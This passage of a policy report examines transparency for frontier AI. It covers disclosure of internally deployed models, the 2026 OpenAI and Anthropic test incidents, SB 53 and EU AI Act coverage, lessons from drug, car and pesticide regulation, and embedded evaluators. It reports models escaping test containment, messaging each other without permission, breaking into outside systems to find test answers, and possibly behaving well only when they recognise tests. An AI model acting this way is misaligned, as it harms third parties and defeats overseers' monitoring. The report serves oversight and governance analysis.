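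Outside checking also saves regulators work. The AI Office can use the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing training data summaries to decide which companies to question first, and its small staff can spend the time saved on records that only officials may see.

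## Models used only inside the company

Users can test a released model even if its developer publishes little about it, but outsiders can't test a model that only the company's own staff use. The public then depends on what the developer, an authority or a victim discloses. Models used only internally can already do serious damage. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into another company's systems.

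### What counts as internal deployment

Earlier papers define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues use the term for any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, even if customers can use it too. These tasks, which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. Charnock and colleagues call a model that only the developer can use an "unreleased model".

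A developer might sell a coding model and also let it edit the code that trains the next model. Only the newer, wider definition counts this as internal deployment. The wider definition makes sense because if the model put a hidden flaw in the training code, the damage would be the same whether or not the public could also buy access to the model. But the definition does not clearly cover a model that is still being tested, as all the models in the summer's incidents were, because taking a test is not obviously a privileged task.

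### What to publish and what to send in confidence

Charnock and colleagues sort information about these models into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Information about capabilities helps outsiders judge how fast AI is automating its own development, and information about usage helps them judge how much harm an accident could do. The other two categories cover how the company would prevent an accident or respond to one. They propose giving the public a general account of each category and reserving the sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties, such as independent evaluators.

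| Category | For the public | For regulators and trusted third parties | Main risk of publishing the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few tests of AI research skill; how the model is related to released ones, after a short delay; use of computing power, in normalised form | Computing figures that the company can't summarise or that might speed up a race | Rivals could learn about strategy or a new training run |
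| Usage | Kinds of task, in general terms | Where in the training process the models work, and how independently | Rivals could copy the company's way of working |
| Safety mitigations | Methods of alignment training; a general or redacted account of safeguards | Details of monitors and classifiers | Attackers or misaligned models could evade them |
| Governance | A general account of rules, reporting channels and responses to alerts | Which employees have access; details of audits | Mostly damage to the company's reputation |

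If a company will not answer every question, they would start with four:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors, and what it would do if it saw them
- how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models
- what safety measures are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They prefer a separate document to a section in a system card, because companies publish system cards only when they release a model, and a card could omit work unrelated to that release. Companies could save effort by publishing redacted versions of the summaries that SB 53 already requires them to send to Cal OES.

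That last idea is probably the easiest to adopt, since the documents already exist. But some of the proposed confidentiality seems unnecessary. Charnock and colleagues ask how long models generally work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), but would share details of autonomy only with trusted third parties. The public could learn a good deal about the risk from an answer as broad as "hours", which would reveal almost nothing about how a company works. Protecting a company's reputation is also a poor reason for secrecy, unless confidentiality makes the company more candid, as Charnock and colleagues believe it can.

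For now, they would let companies decide what to publish. They acknowledge that a developer could understate its models' risks if nobody outside can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written report could later be used against the company. That deterrent works only if the truth comes out, and in July it came out partly because the models had attacked someone else.

### The incidents of summer 2026

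During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated with one another without permission. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and OpenAI, mainly to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

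OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and gaining unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Anthropic found three incidents of its own, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its newest model stopped when it concluded that its target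 was real, but an older one, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

The public learned about these events in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | To whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public and law enforcement | An attack by AI agents, source unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face and the public | Its own models were responsible |
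| 27 July | Anthropic | Its testing partner and the three organisations, one of which it could not yet reach | Unauthorised access by Claude |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The public | The main model was never meant for release, and models had also used a few accounts on other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | The public | Three incidents, with their causes |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The public | A full technical report |

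METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published a separate investigation of the OpenAI models' behaviour on 26 August. OpenAI had given less detail at first. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Four days later, Hugging Face issued a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026).

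Both developers still informed the public faster than SB 53 would have required them to inform California. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July and published the next day. Anthropic identified its incidents by 24 July and published on 30 July. SB 53's deadline of 15 days from discovery would have let both wait until early August to report to Cal OES.

Their speed is only modest evidence that companies will disclose such failures voluntarily. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long. Anthropic had more choice, because neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything. But it was following OpenAI's example, at a time when people across the industry were asking questions.

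### Why SB 53 did not apply

California told Pho that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident clearly did not apply. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The damage was also far below the level of a catastrophic risk.

The provision on deception is harder to dismiss. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so a regulator could have argued that the exclusion did not apply and that the models had shown a greater risk of catastrophe. The regulator would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not merely that they broke through its controls.

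The confidential summaries of internal-use risks would probably not have alerted California either, because a company can't report a risk it hasn't recognised, whether to the public or to a regulator. A summary sent at the end of June could have included the late-May signs only if the people preparing it knew about them and understood them, which the leaders handling the July security incident did not.

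In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

This would cover both the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches at Anthropic, even though nobody was hurt. But the words "third party" would exclude much of the activity before the attack, when the agents were exploiting OpenAI's own systems. Those early signs were the best chance to prevent the attack. A better definition would include a model that gets past its own developer's controls, even if it reaches no one else.

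OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and its change of mind drew some suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. He thought the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but also that the safeguards might be necessary. SB 53's compute threshold would exempt many small developers anyway, unless the Legislature lowered it.

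### Whether the EU Act covers models under test

Lawyers in Europe disagree about when the AI Act starts to apply to a model. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI was never going to sell the research model that did most of the damage, so on a plain reading the Act might not apply to it.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they had planned closed tests and that the models reached real systems by accident. It also covers only work done before a model's release. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 all became products, so the exclusion could cover only the tests that took place before their release. Anthropic did not publish a date for each incident.

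According to Stanciuc, people who spoke to Bloomberg argued that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Commission could use this argument to focus on a company's safety process instead of treating the experiment itself as the breach. The argument would be easier to make about a model on the market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, than about a research prototype that the company had no duty to assess.

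The Code of Practice gives some support to this wider view. Charnock and colleagues point out that signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, and must describe how they have used the model in their own development work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories, but the Code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes.

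A narrow reading of the Act would exempt developers from its safety duties at the stage when their models often run with the fewest safeguards, while a broad reading could burden ordinary experiments that endanger no one. Based on the incidents, one possible dividing line is whether a model under test could harm people outside the company if its containment fails.

### What the Commission asked for

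OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the Commission's questions to developers of the most advanced models included whether those models ran in environments they could not escape.

Uuk reports that the Commission later pressed both companies for more detail, including where the incidents had affected the EU. It may open formal investigations in December or January. It can do so even while lawyers dispute its authority, and a fine could lead to a court ruling on how far the exclusion extends. The Commission's questions also go beyond what the companies published, since neither company's public account breaks down the effects in the EU.

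### What the public accounts added

The clearest benefit of OpenAI's publication was that it led Anthropic to look for the same problem. Anthropic found signs of unauthorised internet access on the first day of its review. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, Anthropic might not have looked, and the organisations whose systems its models had entered might still not know. A regulator could have circulated an anonymous warning, as NASA does in aviation, but SB 53 requires only a yearly summary.

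A regulator would have struggled to find Anthropic's incidents by itself. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed. If an official had read 1,000 of those runs chosen at random, the chance of seeing even one of the six would have been:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.04

The official would have had to read about 15,400 to have a 50% chance. Anthropic could search all of them, and had a reason to because of OpenAI's account.

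Other developers also learned about designing tests. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the attack. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents kept trying increasingly risky methods when they could not succeed, so a developer might reduce the danger by removing impossible tasks or rewarding a model for giving up. A regulator checking OpenAI's legal compliance would have had little reason to share these findings with OpenAI's competitors.

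Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other companies to prepare in advance an open-weight model that they can run on their own machines. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material, so the staff had to use an open-weight model instead. This information came from the victim, so a confidential report by OpenAI would probably have left it out.

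Readers could also compare OpenAI's accounts over time. In July OpenAI (2026) described a highly isolated test environment and wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. In August it disclosed the signs that staff had seen in May and admitted that the monitors it used for many training runs and most internal coding work had not been running on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have given it more than a day's warning before the models breached Hugging Face.

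That admission is a good test of Charnock and colleagues' proposals. They would ask a company what safety measures it applies to its internal models, and they cite OpenAI's published description of how it monitors coding agents as evidence that companies can answer. But that description was about coding agents, and the gap was in the cybersecurity tests. Asking which uses of its models a company does not monitor would be more useful. Even a general answer from OpenAI would have given outsiders reason to ask about the tests, though the company could fairly have withheld the details until it closed the gap.

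The public accounts still left out material that an authority could demand. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected. OpenAI wrote in July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. California alleges in its lawsuit that there were at least 80 losses of control, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them were minor.

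## Evidence from medicines, cars and pesticides

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and California has not yet published anything from its confidential reports. Regulators of medicines, cars and pesticides, however, have relied on unpublished company data for decades. In a few cases, outsiders have been able to compare the data the regulator held with what everyone else believed.

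### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. A protocol sets out the methods in advance, including the primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. The company then reports the results using those methods and gives the FDA the raw data, which its statisticians reanalyse. When companies wrote up their trials for medical journals, they had far more freedom to choose which trials and results to present.

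Turner, Matthews et al. (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with any journal article they could find on each. The trials tested 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 and included 12,564 patients. The reviews of the four newest drugs were on the FDA's website. For the other eight, the researchers used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

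| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the articles would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) successful. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement, the drug had not shown a significant benefit on the primary outcome, and the article highlighted a better result instead. Nine of the 11 articles left out the primary result.

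The researchers also compared the size of the benefit, using the formula

g = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / standard deviation

The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs, the excess ranged from 11% to 69%. All 12 drugs still worked better than placebo.

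The difference between 0.41 and 0.31 matters a lot to anyone planning a new trial, even though it is small for patients. If patients' results follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen patient on the drug does better than one on placebo 61% of the time at 0.41 and 59% of the time at 0.31. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.41, a researcher needs about 94 patients in each group. If the true benefit is 0.31, the trial needs about 164 in each group, and one with 94 would have little more than an even chance of detecting it.

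This result is a problem for supporters of open checking, because the regulator's files were more accurate than the open literature. Peer reviewers had approved the articles and anyone could criticise them, but readers could not have detected the unpublished trials or the changed outcomes. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later study of 105 depression trials, found that ten negative trials had been published as positive, and concluded that nobody could have known this without the FDA's reviews.

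The FDA had an advantage because it could demand every trial and because companies wrote their protocols in advance. Secrecy did not make the files more accurate. Turner and colleagues found the discrepancy by reading the FDA's reviews, and could have found it much earlier if all the reviews had been easy to get.

Most doctors read journals, not FDA reviews. Prozac, the oldest drug in the study, had been on sale for 20 years when the comparison appeared. The FDA satisfied the first four of the substitution argument's five premises fairly well here, but its findings did not reach many of the people who relied on the drugs. It also held back some of the least favorable numbers. When researchers requested its files on six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the FDA left out the average improvement for nine sound trials in which the drug had shown no significant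 benefit. The researchers found data for four of the nine on a manufacturer's website.

Reporting has since improved. Journals began to require registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 law made companies report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published benefits were overstated by 0.05, down from 0.10. But the newer drugs also had smaller benefits, so the relative overstatement fell only from about a third to about a fifth. All five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, were still unpublished.

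### Tamiflu and the missing trial reports

In 1999 the FDA approved Tamiflu (oseltamivir), an influenza drug made by Roche. The agency concluded that the trials had not shown that Tamiflu reduced complications such as pneumonia, and made Roche state this on the label. But the US health department publicly said the drug would cut hospital admissions and save lives, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said it reduced complications. By 2009 the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug.

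Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most of these claims to a single 2003 analysis of ten trials run by the manufacturer. They were updating a review for the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that assesses medical evidence, and wanted the clinical study reports. These are the full accounts of trials that companies write for regulators, and they often run to thousands of pages. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, German assessors checked for 12 items needed to judge a trial and found complete information on 90% of them in the study reports, compared with 46% in journal articles.

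Roche gave several reasons for refusing. In October 2009 it said that another group was already doing a similar analysis. It then offered a contract that would have required the researchers to keep both the data and the contract's existence secret. In December it publicly promised full reports within days, but delivered about 3,200 pages of extracts. In April 2011 Roche made the substitution argument itself, writing that reviewing detailed information on medicines was the role of regulatory authorities.

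The researchers then learned from the EMA that it did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials. The EMA had the power to demand the reports but apparently had never asked for them, so the argument's first premise failed. The same could happen under the AI Act, since developers hand over most of their documentation only when the AI Office asks for it.

The Cochrane team eventually obtained 107 study reports from the EMA, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, used 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants in their formal analysis. Their main findings for adults were:

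- Symptoms began to ease after 6.3 days instead of 7, a gain of 16.8 hours.
- Treatment had no significant effect on hospital admissions.
- Fewer treated patients reported pneumonia, but five trials with a more thorough diagnostic form found no significant difference.
- Treatment caused one extra case of nausea for every 28 patients and one of vomiting for every 22.
- As a preventive, the drug avoided one case of influenza with symptoms for every 33 people who took it.

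Jefferson and colleagues could not settle whether Tamiflu prevents complications, because the trials had not defined pneumonia or other complications. The FDA had said something close to this on the label 15 years earlier. But it had not publicly challenged the health department's larger claims, and its more cautious judgement did not stop the government from building a stockpile.

The argument continued after the data were published, but readers can at least see why the estimates differ. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by Roche, which also found that the drug shortened symptoms by about a day, but only in patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. The Cochrane team had counted everyone who received treatment. Its figure may be more useful to a doctor who treats patients before their test results arrive, while a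 doctor who can test quickly may prefer the later one.

Roche appears to have lost no trade secrets. Doshi and colleagues saw no commercially sensitive information in the EMA's copies, which the agency had only lightly redacted. Roche risked losing sales if governments came to think less of the drug, but trade secrets law is not meant to prevent that.

### The European Medicines Agency starts publishing

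In 2010, while the Cochrane team was still asking for the Tamiflu reports, the EMA announced plans to publish study reports routinely. It adopted Policy 0070 in 2014 and published the first reports in October 2016. The policy applies whether or not a medicine's application for approval succeeds. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists study reports, trial protocols and statistical methods among the published material.

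The policy is a good test of how much in a regulator's files is really secret. A company may propose to redact commercially confidential information, but it has to justify each redaction, and the EMA decides. In the first year, companies proposed 454 redactions and the EMA rejected 76% of them, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). The most common reason was a weak justification, followed by the information already being public. The EMA published 1.3 million pages and accepted commercial redactions on 134 of them, or about one page in 10,000. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, developers decide on their own redactions and no official routinely reviews them.

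Every company complied in the first year. The EMA did not measure whether any of them lost business. In a survey of 131 users of the website, 62% worked in or for the pharmaceutical industry and only 14% were academic researchers. Some of the industry users said they used the site to follow competitors.

Redactions to protect patients removed more content than redactions to protect companies. In half of the 54 applications, the company redacted every case narrative, the description of what happened to an individual patient. This makes the reports less useful for studying side effects. One company also failed to lock a redaction, so readers could see the text underneath. A member of the public reported the error the day after publication, and the EMA took the documents down within hours.

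The policy's main weakness has been that it depends on the agency's time and money. The EMA stopped publishing at the end of 2018 because it had to move from London to Amsterdam after Brexit, and the pandemic then prolonged the break. According to *Policy 0070 relaunch* (Quigley, 2023), the agency made an exception for COVID-19 medicines from 2020. For other medicines it resumed only in September 2023, starting with new active substances, and it widened the policy in 2025. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists 5,370 documents published that year, from 92 applications and other procedures.

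The policy doesn't cover data that companies submitted before 2015, so researchers have to request it. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) shows that the agency received 732 requests for documents in 2025 and refused only 14, but had 421 in a queue that it had not begun to process. The industry made 45% of the requests and academics 18%. Prescrire, a French publisher of independent drug reviews, has criticised the queues and the release of documents in instalments, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine.

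A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee publication either. A separate EU law requires those who run clinical trials to post a summary of the results, normally within a year of the trial's end. Formindep (2026), a French group that campaigns for independent medical information, wrote to the EMA's management board in June to complain that many were failing to do so. The AI Accountability Lab's list of missing training data summaries points to a similar problem in AI.

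### Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road

Regulators had approved Volkswagen's diesel cars using the usual laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers at a standard pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. American law also required Volkswagen to tell the EPA about any device that weakened the emissions controls. Volkswagen did not disclose its software, which used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise the test and turned the controls down the rest of the time.

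Engineers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem without access to Volkswagen's documents. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid them to measure the emissions of diesel cars in normal driving. It expected diesel cars sold in America to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove the cars over five routes in California. They published the results in May 2014.

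| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

Both Volkswagens met the emissions limit on the rollers in California's own laboratory. That made their road results suspicious, because a broken exhaust system would normally fail in both places.

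The engineers did not know the cause, and a regulator had to establish it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December 2014. California's Air Resources Board tested the repaired cars, found that emissions were still too high and kept asking for an explanation. The authorities said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without one, and in September 2015 the company confessed to using software that cheated emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

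The outside engineers had an advantage over regulators because they measured what the cars emitted on real roads rather than checking whether they passed the legal test. Their report did not harm honest manufacturers, since it contained no trade secrets, and its findings on BMW were favorable.

Publishing test results had achieved much less in Europe. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limits allowed, yet no European authority found Volkswagen's software. A European Parliament inquiry later criticised the Commission and national governments for not following up. The American tests had more effect because officials who could withhold approval pursued the results.

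### Glyphosate and the right to see safety studies

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies had asked somewhat different questions, and the cancer agency used only publicly available research, while EFSA also had unpublished studies from the manufacturers. Outside scientists could not tell how much of the disagreement came from those studies.

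Four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the unpublished cancer studies, and the researcher Anthony Tweedale asked for two studies the agency had used in setting a safe daily intake. EFSA refused to release important parts of the studies, mainly to protect the companies' commercial interests. On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals, in Hautala v EFSA and Tweedale v EFSA.

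The Court relied on an EU rule that presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that relates to emissions into the environment, so commercial interests cannot block access. Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, and the Court held that the rule covers studies of its potential harm as well as figures on how much they use. The presumption would not apply to a request for an AI developer's documentation.

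Outsiders had begun scrutinising the studies before the rulings, because EFSA had already released some of the raw data. In 2017 Christopher Portier, an American statistician, wrote to the Commission's president that he had found eight significant increases in tumours that EFSA had missed. EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency replied that the findings did not change their conclusions. Portier had worked for lawyers suing Monsanto, so he had an interest in the answer, as did the manufacturers who supplied the studies. In 2023 the EU approved glyphosate for another ten years. Greater access has made the regulator's judgement easier to criticise but has not overturned it.

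The dispute also changed the law. More than a million Europeans signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate and for public studies in pesticide assessments. The EU did not ban it, but adopted Regulation 2019/1381, known as the Transparency Regulation, which has applied since March 2021:

- EFSA publishes the studies in an application early in its assessment, and invites comments and other relevant data.
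- Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of studies before they start, so that a company cannot quietly drop one with a bad result.
- Companies may keep certain kinds of information secret, such as manufacturing processes and business strategy, if they show that disclosure could cause significant harm.
- Publication does not give rivals permission to use the studies in their own applications.

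The last rule protects much of the studies' commercial value, as the American rules in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto did.

The rule on notifying studies addresses a problem that Turner and colleagues found in medicine and that pesticide regulators also had. In 2023 two Swedish researchers, Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, examined 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain that companies had submitted to the American EPA. The companies had not submitted nine of them to the European authorities, who had the power to demand safety data but did not know these studies existed. Mie and Rudén found the omissions by comparing the two regulators' records, which they could not have done if both had been secret.

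### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases are not a random sample. People study Volkswagen and Tamiflu because something went wrong, while a regulator that catches a fault in private may leave no public record of it. The antidepressant study is better evidence in this respect because it covered all the relevant trials of 12 drugs and included the regulator's successes as well as the journals' failures.

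That study's encouraging result for regulators may not apply to AI. The FDA could recognise a changed outcome because the company had committed to a protocol before the trial. AI developers can usually choose their tests, prompts and scoring rules as they go along, and an official who receives the final score may not know how many versions came before it. A confidential file of such scores would be no more reliable than a system card. An AI regulator would have the FDA's advantage only if a law made developers register their main safety tests before running them and report every result.

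The FDA can also keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied, and the authorities used a similar power against Volkswagen. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. An AI regulator therefore has less leverage over a company that is slow to answer, although the Commission can later fine the company or restrict its model.

The EMA publishes evidence about what a medicine does and keeps most details of how to make it confidential. A developer could reasonably ask for the same treatment, publishing its test methods and results but disclosing its training recipe only to the regulator. But a model's training recipe is part of the evidence, because researchers cannot properly judge a test score without knowing whether the questions were in the training data, whereas they can judge a drug trial without knowing how the factory made the pills. AI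 test data would be easier to publish in one respect, because results for individual questions contain no patient health information. Hazardous questions in biological tests would be harder to publish, and drug trials have no equivalent.

The car tests are the closest parallel for released models, since outsiders can run their own tests without the developer's files. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have also disagreed about whether newer models behave well only because they recognise a test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. There is also no agreed measure of deception in models comparable to the grams per mile used for the Jetta's emissions, and nobody outside the company can independently test an unreleased model.

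The largest difference from medicines may be how quickly AI models are replaced. Prozac was the same drug in 2008 as in 1987, so a late correction still helped patients. Doctors were still prescribing Tamiflu when the Cochrane team's review appeared, more than four years after Roche's first refusal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. The EMA aims to publish trial data 60 days after a medicine's approval. On that schedule, the data on Fable 5 would have come out only a few weeks before its successor. Someone choosing a model needs the evidence to be public on the day of release. Scientists can use it for longer, as shown by the correction to DeepMind's Chinchilla paper two years after publication.

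## Access for auditors and approved researchers

A developer can show selected outsiders evidence that it will not publish. These arrangements differ mainly in who picks the outsiders, what they may examine and how much they can tell everyone else. Each restores some of the checking that publication allows, but replication and criticism from people who were not selected are the hardest to restore, because they require evidence that anyone can use.

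### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two small early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluators had planned on two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so that they could clear up questions about early drafts. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

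Evaluators on site can compare a company's documents with what its staff tell them and with how its systems behave. The public benefits only if the evaluators can report what they find. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication, and the last column of the table lists what an outside scientist could do at each level.

| Level | What the public learns | What an outsider can do |
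|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that there was an assessment | Nothing |
| Statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Count assessments and ask about missing results |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Criticise the conclusions and follow up the recommendations |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and reasoning | Criticise the reasoning, reanalyse any published data and reuse the methods |

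They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, with a timetable. They also want evaluators to stay permanently and to investigate serious incidents as they occur, because companies now replace models quickly.

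Some developers may agree to take part only with an exit clause that lets them block publication of the findings. Suppose that 30 of 100 assessments are unfavourable and developers block half of those. Readers would see 85 reports, of which 15, or 18%, were unfavourable, instead of the true 30%. Unpublished trials distorted the research on antidepressants in the same way. Under the version of the clause that Charnock and colleagues describe, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of a blocked assessment, so readers could see that 15 reports were missing.

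### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

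| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Safety practices, incidents and alignment, according to Amodei's pledge | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Limited to the agreed scope |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
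| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

The right to publish is formally similar. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not silence METR, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that the company could still require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

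The larger difference is in the choice of topic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests OpenAI runs on a model's alignment after pre-training. Apollo Research will send six people to look for models that try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Both topics are important, but an assessor with an agreed scope may not be able to pursue an unexpected problem elsewhere in the company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same view, although he considered the four assessors credible and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

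OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, which could keep a report from being published until the next model is released. Checking a report for secrets need not take that long. For example, METR finished an assessment at Anthropic on 29 October and published it on 5 November.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that the assessors could publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights. This term is worth copying because it lets readers judge how far to trust a favourable verdict, even though they can't see the evidence behind it.

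### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows how much a reader gains from this kind of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for about eleven weeks, roughly nine times the effort of the March pilot. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

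METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

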